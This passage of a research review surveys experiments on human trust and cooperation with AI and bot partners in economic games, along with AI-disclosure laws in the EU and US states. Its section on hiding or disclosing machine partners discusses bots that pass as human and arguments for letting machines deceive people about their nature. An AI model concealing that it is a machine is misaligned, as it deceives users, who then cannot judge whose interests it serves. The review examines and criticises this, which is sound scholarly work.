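| Points returned to the trustor, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
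| Picked Earth, the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer they would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but some are tiny. Niszczota and Antoniou cite the last row as evidence that people resent unfair offers from machines. But Dvorak and colleagues found that responders demanded only 0.05 points more from ChatGPT, or half a percent of the pot. That difference is too small to strongly support the claim about resentment.

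In the United States, Karpus and colleagues found that people trusted an AI but were reluctant to repay it. The trust game here showed the opposite pattern. Trust fell by 12 percentage points when ChatGPT decided for the other player, while trustees returned only 8% less. The small drop in repayment makes sense if trustees care about who gets the money, since whatever they returned to ChatGPT went to a person. They could also return an intermediate amount, whereas the American trustees had to either share the money or leave the trustor with nothing.

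People also seemed to care whether their partner had deliberately handed over the decision. Dvorak and colleagues combined all seven decisions into an index from roughly 0 to 1, with higher scores for more trusting, cooperative and generous choices. When ChatGPT took over at random, the index was 0.69 with human partners and 0.65 with ChatGPT. When partners chose whether to delegate, it was 0.71 with partners who decided themselves and 0.63 with ChatGPT, so the gap doubled.

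Dvorak and colleagues conclude that delegation does not make people less prosocial. But they compared only the choices people made when facing ChatGPT, which were slightly but not significantly less prosocial when the other player had deliberately delegated. This comparison would not detect any extra goodwill towards people who kept the decision for themselves.

Personalisation made no detectable difference to how people treated ChatGPT. Participants thought the personalised version reflected the other person somewhat better, rating it 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.54 for the standard version. Even the higher rating is just below the middle of the scale, which suggests that few people felt they were dealing with the person it represented.

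### Who lost money

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an earlier version of the paper, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) reported that involving AI lowered expected payoffs by 6%, with losses ranging from about 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. These figures come from a simulation that matched people's choices towards ChatGPT with each other. They therefore describe two humans who each wrongly believe that ChatGPT is deciding for the other, which never happened in the experiment.

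The published version also simulates what happens when ChatGPT's actual decisions count, with quite different results. Average payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the first two and was generous in the third. They fell in the coordination game, where it rarely picked Earth. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reported that both players lost money, which is wrong for most of the games.

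The prisoner's dilemma shows how both simulations can be right. Two cooperators get 5 points each and two defectors get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 8 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The cooperation rates in the experiment (56% with humans and 49% with ChatGPT) imply these average earnings:

| Pair | First player | Second player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who know that they face a person | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
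| Two people who each think that they face ChatGPT | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| A person, and ChatGPT deciding for a second person | 6.53 | 2.96 | 4.75 |

Both players earn 3% less in the second row than in the first, as in the earlier paper. In the third row, the pair earns more in total, but the person who relied on ChatGPT earns about a third less than in the first. Most of that loss comes from ChatGPT always cooperating with people who defect about half the time. If people had cooperated with ChatGPT as often as with a human, the person relying on it would still have earned only 3.24 points.

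The trust game was different, because ChatGPT often trusted but was not very trustworthy. Trustors earned less when ChatGPT was randomly chosen to decide for the trustee. People who refused to trust it therefore made a reasonable choice, though they couldn't have known this from the instructions.

### When people did not know who was deciding

In the opaque treatment, participants behaved much as they did towards a known human, although they said afterwards that they expected others to delegate. The index was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for known humans in the random treatment.

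ChatGPT made about 41% of the decisions in the opaque treatments. If people had weighed the chances of facing a human or ChatGPT in that proportion, and treated each as they did in the transparent treatments, the index would have been about 0.68. With around 500 participants in each treatment, the difference between 0.68 and 0.71 is probably not due to chance. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that, when in doubt, people act as if they were dealing with a human.

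That may be true, but the opaque treatment both hid who was deciding and asked for one choice instead of two. Participants in the transparent treatments had to say how they would treat a human and how they would treat ChatGPT, and being asked for both choices may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed another group that knew ChatGPT was deciding and made only one choice.

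### Handing decisions to ChatGPT

Participants delegated 38% of their decisions when the other player would know and 41% when the delegation was secret. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.010), and Dvorak and colleagues suggest that participants expected a worse reaction to open delegation. Participants also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate, although they considered both acceptable on average.

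Delegating also saved effort, because only participants who made a decision themselves had to write a short justification. This probably raised the rate of delegation whether or not it was secret. It can't explain why secret delegation was more common, because the saving was the same in both cases.

Participants delegated the trustor's decision more than half the time. In the stag hunt, they delegated only 24% of the time when delegation was open and 28% when it was secret. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, but Dvorak and colleagues think most people wanted to cooperate and did not want to risk ChatGPT defecting.

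In the trust game, most participants let ChatGPT decide for them whether to trust someone, yet trust fell when ChatGPT decided how much to repay. The trustor risks 2 points in both cases, but could easily be more confident that ChatGPT will judge a stranger well than that it will give money back.

### Telling ChatGPT's decisions from human ones

Dvorak and colleagues also showed pairs of decisions to about 650 people who had not played, and paid them a bonus for identifying which one came from ChatGPT. They beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. In the coordination game they did worse than chance, presumably because they expected a machine to pick the obvious planet.

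A single choice reveals little about whether a human or ChatGPT made it, though. If humans cooperate in half of all prisoner's dilemmas and ChatGPT always does, the two choices are identical in half of the pairs, and judges can only guess. Even a perfect judge would then be right about 75% of the time. When the judges could also read a justification, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's explanations were more technical and often mentioned expected payoffs.

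### Why trust fell this time

Schniter and colleagues gave each trustor only one kind of partner, while Dvorak and colleagues asked each person to decide about both. People who see the two questions together may feel they should answer them differently, or may act on a slight preference they would otherwise ignore. This could explain why trust fell with ChatGPT but not with the robots. It also fits the results of the opaque treatment, where people made only one choice and the gap disappeared.

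However, meeting both kinds of partner is not enough to produce a gap. Participants in the experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Bazazi and colleagues also met both, yet treated them much alike at first. They met one partner at a time, so answering for both partners in the same game could still have a stronger effect. Nobody appears to have tested this directly with the same machine partner.

The studies also differed in what trustors knew. Both Schniter and colleagues and Houser and colleagues let them know that the machine's returns came from real people. Dvorak and colleagues showed participants examples of ChatGPT's answers to unrelated tasks, but nothing about how it played. This could matter because Houser and colleagues' trustors sent less, even to a human, when they hadn't seen the record of past returns.

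The coordination game is the clearest evidence that participants were unsure about ChatGPT. Both players want to match, so even a participant who cares less about the partner benefits from picking the same planet. The drop in the share choosing Earth, from 69% to 60%, therefore probably reflects doubt about what ChatGPT would choose.

The stag hunt points in the same direction. Two cooperators got 8 points each and two defectors got 4 each, while a lone cooperator got 1 and the defector got 5. If q is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 + 7q points on average and defecting is worth 4 + q, so a selfish player should cooperate when

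1 + 7q > 4 + q, which means q > 1/2.

A player who has no idea what ChatGPT will do, and so puts q at one half, has no financial reason to prefer either choice. A slightly more pessimistic player expects to earn more by defecting. Caring less about the partner could also lead players to defect, because an altruistic player would cooperate at slightly worse odds.

Participants expected AI to be less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, rating it 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.25 for humans. They also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person (2.99 compared with 3.26), which may explain the lower ultimatum offers and repayments.

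The earlier version of the paper relates these attitudes to how differently each person treated humans and ChatGPT. The average gap on the index was about 0.06. It was 0.017 larger for each extra point of agreement that AI is hard to predict. The gap was 0.036 smaller for each extra point of agreement that AI is trustworthy, so a two-point difference in trust would be enough to erase the average gap.

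Older participants and those more concerned about equality with AI also showed a smaller gap, while those who took longer to complete the experiment showed a larger one. Experience with ChatGPT made no detectable difference. Nearly half the participants had used it before, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Attitudes, age, experience and the other measured factors together explain only about 7% of the variation in the gap. Participants answered the questions after playing, so some may have described AI as untrustworthy to justify having refused to trust it. Dvorak and colleagues regard a general lack of trust as only a preliminary explanation.

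The American trustors in Karpus and colleagues' study are a problem for any account that attributes low trust in machines to missing information. They had never seen the AI play, yet they expected as much cooperation from it as from a human, even when the instructions did not mention how it reasoned. Not knowing how a machine behaves may therefore reduce trust only if people suspect that it behaves badly.

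Participants may also have felt less obliged to trust ChatGPT. As with the coin in Dunning and colleagues' experiment, a person still received the money, but refusing the risk did not insult that person's character. Schniter and colleagues' robot with a beneficiary had the same features, yet investment did not fall. However, trustors in that experiment could choose how much to send, rather than only accept or refuse a fixed risk.

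The best-supported explanation is that players had lower and less certain expectations, because this can explain the results in the coordination game and the stag hunt as well as the fall in trust. Choosing for both partners at once may have made the difference larger, but its contribution is unknown.

In *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*, a registered experiment from 2024, each participant plays a trust game with ChatGPT three times, once with it instructed to act selfishly, once with it instructed to act fairly, and once with neither instruction. If people send about as little to the uninstructed version as to the selfish one, they probably expect ChatGPT to be selfish by default. If they send much more to the version they know has been instructed to be fair, describing how an AI behaves may be enough to restore trust.

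### Other games with language models

People may also expect language models to reason better than humans. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with 72 students in a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, everyone chooses zero, because players would want to guess below any higher average.

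The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's language model. The share choosing zero rose from 4% to 15% (11 people). Six of them said the models would reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that everyone could share the prize.

Both models actually chose 50. The students who chose zero had greatly overestimated them, but it cost them nothing, since any number below 50 would have beaten two models that chose 50. (These were also models from 2023.)

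Every student played against humans before playing against the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they understood the game better by then. In one session, the three-player game against humans was the first task. Without that session, the average difference shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The instructions were also confusing because they first described the opponents as participants in the same session, then asked students to suppose these opponents were language models.

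If the result is real, it suggests that one reason people may distrust ChatGPT as a trustee is that they expect it to play like a textbook economic agent, which would return nothing. They could still cooperate with it in games where cooperation pays, and four of the students seem to have reasoned this way about sharing the prize.

Players can lose more by expecting a model to tolerate defection. In August 2023, 304 students in Cologne played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which GPT-4 moved first. With neutral instructions, 41% defected in the first round. GPT-4 responded to defection by cooperating less, and these students averaged 102 points, compared with 169 for those who had cooperated at the start. Part of that difference may reflect how the two groups played later, but many students seem not to have expected retaliation.

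Students also defected more often in the first round when the instructions described the game as a competition (44%) than when they said that the two players had a joint enemy (32%). None of the students played with a human partner, so the experiment can't show whether they would have defected less often against one.

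## Hiding or disclosing that the partner is a machine

In a repeated game, a machine may gain cooperation by playing well but lose it because people know it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) separated these two effects in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* by telling about half of their participants the truth about their partner and lying to the rest.

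### A bot that passes as human

The 698 participants, recruited online in the United States and Canada, each played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, sometimes forgives a lapse and punishes prolonged defection.

Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they had been told about their partner. Telling them that a bot was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. The paper shows the four groups only as curves, but if the label had the same effect for both kinds of partner, these figures imply roughly the following averages.

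| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 46% (170 people) | About 36% (180 people) |
| Bot | About 51% (160 people) | About 41% (188 people) |

Under the same label, participants cooperated about 5 percentage points more with the bot than with a person, but labeling either partner a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 points. The bot therefore drew more cooperation than a correctly labeled person only when participants thought it was a person. An experiment that labeled every partner truthfully would have found 46% cooperation with people and 41% with bots. This 5-point gap would have shown only half of the label's effect, because the bot's better play would have offset the rest.

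The bot's advantage came mostly from later rounds. Cooperation between humans declined during the game, while cooperation with bots stayed about level.

Prejudice explains only part of the 10-point penalty, because partners respond to how participants treat them. S++ has a target payoff, which starts at the level of mutual cooperation and falls when the bot earns less. As the target falls, the bot makes fewer attempts to establish mutual cooperation. Participants defected more on disclosed bots, so those bots' targets fell further, which probably reduced cooperation even more.

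The opening rounds measure prejudice more cleanly. In the first round, when nobody had seen the partner play, the label made no significant difference to cooperation. In the second and third rounds, participants cooperated significantly less with supposed bots, even after the researchers accounted for how often the partner had cooperated. At cooperation rates near 50%, the estimates correspond to gaps of about 3 percentage points in the first round and 12 in the second. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the penalty began in the second round.

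The researchers excluded people who couldn't recall the label afterwards. Some of those who remained may not have believed it, and if so, the true effect of the belief is larger than 10 points.

### Fifty rounds of experience

Participants cooperated less with supposed bots throughout the 50 rounds, and the researchers found no sign that the gap closed. Disclosed bots eventually matched the cooperation rate between people who knew they were playing with people, but only because that rate had fallen so much.

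Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better when they treat it like a human. These participants cooperated no more than those who hadn't received the advice.

The advice was probably sound. People who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 with bots and 0.52 with humans. This may be partly because a cooperative partner makes a player both richer and more willing to cooperate, but S++ did reward cooperation. However, the message didn't describe how the bot played, so someone who thought it would cooperate regardless would still have expected to earn more by defecting.

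### Choosing between human and AI candidates

A more recent set of experiments let people choose which kind of partner to trust. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, recruited 975 people in Britain and the United States for a trust game with two candidate trustees. The trustor had 10 points and could ask both candidates one question. After reading their replies, the trustor invested all 10 points in one candidate or kept them. The researchers tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate returned between 0 and 30 points.

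Each mixed group had five human trustors, five human candidates and five bot candidates run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the bots the rules of the game and a personality, but no strategy. Trustors met a new random pair of candidates in each round and didn't know their names, so they could learn about humans and bots in general but not about a particular candidate. After each round, they saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they hadn't chosen.

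In the first study, the researchers did not label the bots. Bots returned an average of 19.1 points and humans 11.4, so trusting either was profitable on average, but trusting bots was far more so. Bots also wrote longer messages, averaging 120 characters compared with 48. A trustor who always picked the longer message would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one. In the second half of the game, trustors chose a bot in only 63% of such rounds, which is about what they would have done by picking at random, since some pairs contained two bots.

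Trustors seem to have noticed that some candidates were generous but not to have learned which ones. They expected 13.7 points from bots, over 5 fewer than bots actually gave, and 12.8 from humans, about 1.4 more than humans gave. Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these expectations and found that trustors attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots.

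In the second study, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in one condition they marked each candidate with a human or bot icon. The third study repeated this with 18 rounds instead of 10. The table shows how often trustors chose each option. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Study and rounds | Chose a human | Chose a bot | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
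| Study 1, bots hidden, all rounds | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Study 2, bots disclosed, first two rounds | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Study 2, bots disclosed, second half | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| Study 3, bots hidden, second half | 41% | 50% | 9% |

These percentages understate how strongly trustors preferred one kind of candidate, because about four in nine random pairs contained two humans or two bots. If trustors invested equally often in every kind of pair, those choosing between a human and a disclosed bot picked the bot about a third of the time at first and about two thirds later. The evidence for each preference is modest (p = 0.038 and p = 0.045), with only 15 groups per condition, but the same reversal appeared in the third study.

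Disclosure had a larger effect on which partners people trusted than on whether they trusted anyone. Trustors invested in 89% of the early rounds and 93% of the later ones.

### Why trustors avoided bots at first

Low expectations of bots cannot explain the early preference for humans. In the first two rounds with disclosure, trustors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, although this difference could be due to chance.

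Trustors may have wanted the money to go to a person. If nobody benefits from what a bot keeps, and a trustor values each point a human keeps at w points of their own, investing in a human is worth 12.1 + 17.9w. This is more than the 13.7 from investing in a bot if w is above about 0.09. If the trustor learns that bots return 19.1 points and humans 11.4, w has to be above about 0.41 for humans to be the better choice. A slightly generous trustor, with w between these two values, would therefore start with humans and switch to bots as the difference became clear.

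Generosity may be only part of the reason. A trustor who gets back 12 of 30 points ends up with fewer points than the candidate, and von Schenk and colleagues found that people who earned less than their partner cared little about what the partner earned. Trustors may also have felt they owed a person a chance, as Dunning and colleagues' work suggests.

The early preference for humans reduced trustors' earnings only slightly. If the gap in returns was the same as in the first study, trustors earned about 0.7 points less per round than they would have by choosing humans and bots equally often, and their later preference for bots earned them about 0.6 points more. The later preference lasted for more of the game, and trustors in the second study earned more with disclosure than without it. The benefit was smaller in the third study, probably because trustors with more rounds also improved without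 disclosure.

### Why people learned in one experiment but not the other

In the 2019 experiment, the penalty lasted all 50 rounds, while trustors in the 2025 experiments reversed their preference in fewer than ten. The most important difference is probably that a trustor who learns that a machine is reliable can profit from this only by trusting it more, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma can also be tempted to exploit it. S++ punished prolonged defection, so exploiting it was a poor long-term strategy, but participants had to discover that for themselves.

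The trustors also had more evidence to learn from. In most rounds they saw returns from both kinds of candidate, and bots returned about two thirds more than humans. In the 2019 experiment, each participant had only one partner and could not compare it with another. Bots and humans also played much more alike in that experiment, and bots became less cooperative when their partners defected often.

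The two results are therefore compatible. Disclosure can help people learn that a machine is reliable when they see frequent results and gain by relying on it. But it may do lasting damage to cooperation when people can exploit the machine or have never experienced a better outcome. Researchers could test this by having the same bots act as trustors and letting human trustees learn over many rounds that the bots will trust them. If exploitation is the main problem, disclosure should still reduce repayment after the trustees have learned this.

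The label was also unusually informative in the 2025 experiments, because all the bots used the same model and none was selfish. Jiang and colleagues found that all but one of the other language models they tried also returned more than people did, but companies may build agents with less generous aims. If some AI agents repay well and others don't, people will learn little from the label "AI" and will need to know which agent they are dealing with or who runs it.

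### Whether the cost justifies hiding it

Disclosure can harm users as well as the companies that run bots. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* gives the example of a help desk whose bots might solve problems faster if customers took them for people. A customer who knows about the bot may wait for a human and lose time. On this view, a disclosure rule makes people bear the effects of a prejudice that they might prefer to avoid.

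A bot can't ask people for consent to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allows machines to deceive them in some situations. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury judges only the playing.

The comparison with screened auditions is weaker than it looks. A jury knows there is a screen and what it hides, but a customer who takes a bot for a person doesn't know that anything is hidden. The screen also protects musicians from unfair treatment, whereas the researchers say nobody needs to be fairer to machines. That leaves efficiency as the only benefit of hiding the machine, and the researchers accept that it may conflict with respect and dignity.

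The help-desk argument also depends on the bot serving the customer well. If the bot is selling an overpriced warranty, the extra cooperation it gains by passing as human harms the customer. People who don't know they are dealing with a bot can't judge whether it is serving them well, and they can't easily hold the right person responsible if it misleads them.

In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the experiment by arguing for a "right to know" in most situations, or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that human contact has benefits that are hard to measure and that developers pursuing efficiency can easily overlook. An experiment that counts cooperative choices does not measure those benefits.

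Hidden machines may also affect how people treat each other. Suppose people cooperate 10 points less with a known bot than with a known human, and adjust in proportion to how likely they think it is that a partner is a bot. If they thought half of all unlabelled partners were bots, they would cooperate 5 points less with all of them, including the real people. A hidden bot would still get 5 points more cooperation than a disclosed one.

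Some evidence suggests that suspicion is already common. In Jiang and colleagues' human-only groups, 55% of participants wrongly believed at least one player was a bot. But suspicion doesn't always reduce cooperation. People who didn't know whether ChatGPT was deciding for their partner treated that partner much like a human. In the longer games with hidden bots, trustors did invest less often as the rounds went on, particularly those who had misjudged what candidates would return. The effect was small, with trustors keeping their points in only about 9% of the later rounds.

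The case for disclosure is strongest where the machine may serve interests that conflict with the user's, and in those cases the measured downside of disclosure is a poor reason to allow deception. Where a bot does serve the user, its operator can try to reduce that downside without lying, for example by letting people see a record of the bot's results. Simply telling people to treat the bot like a human probably won't be enough, since that advice failed in the 2019 experiment.

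### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must learn this by the start of the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

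The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the AI Act's exception for obvious cases as covering only situations that leave an average person with "almost no doubt". A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings such as financial advice or AI companions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

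AI agents that negotiate, book or buy things must also disclose whom they are acting for. This could matter as much as the AI label, since people in von Schenk and colleagues' experiments shared more with a machine when they knew a person would receive its earnings. The rule doesn't cover messages that a human employee writes with AI help, or AI replies that an employee has properly reviewed and sent. It also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so a European laboratory could still study a bot that passes as human.

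The European Commission says one purpose of the rule is to help people adjust how much they trust a system. The experiments suggest that a label alone may not achieve this. Trustors in the partner-selection game initially used the label to avoid the more generous candidates, and needed several rounds of results before they used it well.

Disclosure rules in the United States vary by state. California had the first chatbot disclosure law, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The law took effect in 2019 and applies only when someone uses a bot to knowingly deceive people in order to encourage a sale or influence an election. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the required intent may be hard to prove in commercial cases. Maine's broader law has required disclosure in consumer transactions since September 2025 whenever a chatbot could lead a reasonable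 consumer to think it is a person, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine are due to take effect in 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Most of these laws require disclosure only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but five states require it regardless. Six require a reminder every three hours for all users, and Connecticut and Washington also require operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human.

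A shop whose bot simply lets customers assume they are talking to a person would therefore probably break the law in the EU and in Maine. In California it might not, unless someone could show that the shop meant to deceive its customers.

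## Talking with a machine partner before playing

In most of the experiments described so far, participants were told whether their partner was a machine and then made a choice, without being able to exchange messages. Customers who know that a shop's agent is a machine can still talk to it. Talking beforehand is one of the most reliable ways to raise cooperation between people in games like the prisoner's dilemma, so it might also shrink the machine penalty.

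Economists call messages sent before a game cheap talk because they cost nothing and aren't binding. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best by defecting, whatever the players have promised. Talk can still increase cooperation if people dislike breaking their word. In a repeated game, it can help even selfish players, because they need some idea of what their partner will do next. People might therefore feel free to break a promise to a machine and still find it useful to hear what the machine plans to do.

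### Scripted messages and spoken promises

In 1996, long before language models existed, Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters published a prisoner's dilemma experiment on promises to people and to human-like computers. In *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human* (2021), Maggioni and Rossignoli list it among the experiments in which participants treated people and machines differently despite identical payoffs.

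In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) added ready-made messages to S++, the learning algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used for their bot. Without messages, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds across four repeated games. The new version, S#, could describe its current plan at the start of each round and take its partner's proposals into account. In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games with each other or with S#. Messages doubled mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#.

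However, participants could not see what kind of partner they had, and many could not tell S# from a person. The experiment shows that a program can use talk roughly as well as people do, but it did not test how people respond to talk from a partner they know is a machine.

Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, told participants what their partner was. Each of 162 students in Pisa played the trustor in a one-shot trust game, choosing between a safe €5 and trusting the trustee. A trustee who betrayed them took €14 and left them nothing. A trustee who honoured their trust got €10 and rolled a die, which gave the trustor €12 unless it landed on 1. Honoured trust was worth €10 to the trustor on average, so a selfish trustor should trust if the chance that the trustee will honour it is above 50%.

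The trustee was a lifelike humanoid robot, a plain loudspeaker box or an actress. The trustee first spoke either a promise to roll the die or a message without a promise.

| Trustee | Trusted after a message without a promise | Trusted after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% |
| Loudspeaker box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

None of the three increases was statistically significant. Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a promise from the robot raised trust among participants who saw it as very human-like, but this conclusion depends on the choices of two people. In that group, all ten participants who heard a promise trusted the robot, as did 11 of the 13 who heard another message. The low trust in the actress is also hard to interpret, because she had to keep a blank face and wear the robot's hair and clothes.

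In Maggioni and Rossignoli's experiment, students in Milan played one round of a prisoner's dilemma online, then met their partner, a PhD student or a humanoid robot, in the laboratory. If the first round had not ended in mutual cooperation, the partner commented on the result half the time, with an apology, a reprimand or an expression of disappointment.

Students who heard a comment cooperated more in the next round. With the robot, 63% cooperated after a comment and 38% without one, compared with 74% and 56% with the human. Comments narrowed the gap between partners from 18 percentage points to 11, although Maggioni and Rossignoli say that comments eliminated it. The study's 305 participants were too few to show whether comments raised cooperation more when they came from the robot, because the estimate of that difference has a margin of error of about 24 points either way.

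### A repeated game with a chatbot

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people talk freely with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. They recruited 234 participants through university laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham, and each participant played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8, so its expected length was five rounds. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none. Participants were paid for one of the seven games, at 8 pence a point.

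All participants knew whether their partner was an AI chatbot or another participant. Some played the AI without chatting, some chatted with it once before each game, and some chatted with it before every round. The rest chatted with another participant before every round. The AI began each game with no memory of earlier ones.

Even a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate in this game. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Defecting on this partner gains 7 points now (37 instead of 30) but costs 13 points (17 instead of 30) in every later round. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

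13δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which means δ ≥ 7/20 = 0.35.

When the probability of another round is 0.8, a player can expect four more rounds, so defecting gains 7 points immediately but loses 52 later. Two selfish players who both follow grim trigger will therefore keep cooperating. But two players who expect each other to defect will keep defecting, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

Which of these happens depends on what players expect. The table gives the expected points for a whole game if each player either follows grim trigger or always defects.

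| Your strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

If p is the chance that the partner plays grim trigger, a player does better by also playing it when 45p > 17(1 − p), or when p is above about 27%. A chat that raises a player's estimate of p above this threshold can lead a selfish player to cooperate instead of defect, regardless of how that player feels about machines.

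### What one conversation changed

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and most of that difference was already present in the first round. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by less than one further point. In an earlier study by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), with the same payoffs but only human partners, the extra chats added 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later conversations to repair cooperation after a defection. There was little to repair with the AI, which cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games and rarely defected first.

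When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 17 points, and the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. It is therefore very unlikely that people in this setting cooperate much less with an AI than with a person.

Anwar and Georgalos go further and say that communication makes the penalty disappear. Their experiment cannot show this because no participants played with a human without chatting, so there may have been no penalty to remove. In Dvorak and Fehrler's study, people who could not chat cooperated with other humans 26% of the time, compared with 49% with the silent AI in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. These figures are not comparable because partners in Dvorak and Fehrler's study saw the wrong choice one time in ten, which made cooperating riskier.

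The groups also played in different laboratories, with everyone who chatted with the AI in Lancaster and those with a silent AI or a human partner in Birmingham. Human pairs had 40 seconds for each chat, while people chatting with the AI had two minutes. Such differences seem unlikely to produce a 35-point effect, but they could easily produce one of 8 points.

### Estimating people's strategies

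Two people can cooperate equally often while following different plans. One might cooperate whatever the partner does, and the other might be ready to retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos used a statistical method called strategy frequency estimation to tell such plans apart.

The method starts with a list of possible strategies, here six, and works out what each would have done in every round a participant played. It assumes that each person follows one strategy but sometimes slips. If the chance of a slip is 10%, a participant's 30 choices are 9³ = 729 times more likely under a strategy that matches 28 of them than under one that matches 25. A computer then searches for the slip rate and the mix of strategies that make the whole group's choices most likely.

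| Estimated strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Unconditional defection almost disappeared once people could talk. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that, under the same chat rule, people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The difference between human and AI partners is clear for tit-for-tat (p = 0.001) but just short of significant for unconditional cooperation (p = 0.062).

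They warn against reading these figures too literally. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger lead to the same choices until somebody defects, so only rounds after a defection can distinguish them. When participants could chat every time, those made up only 16% of rounds with the AI and 29% with a human.

The word "unconditional" has a further problem. When cooperation with the AI broke down in the games with chat before every round, the participant had defected first 95% of the time. In those games, unconditional cooperators differ from tit-for-tat players by returning to cooperation while the AI is still retaliating. People who do that may be making amends, and might still punish an AI that betrayed them without provocation. The estimates provide very little evidence of how they would respond to such an AI, which is what matters for how closely people would check one.

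### What the messages contained

The AI used the chats to explain how it would play. Before each game in the single-chat treatment, it stated a rule for the game in 98% of its contributions and threatened to punish defection in 96%. It announced tit-for-tat in about half. Participants stated a rule in only 21% of their contributions. Humans playing each other could chat before every round. Their typical contribution was two words long, and only 3% of their contributions contained a rule.

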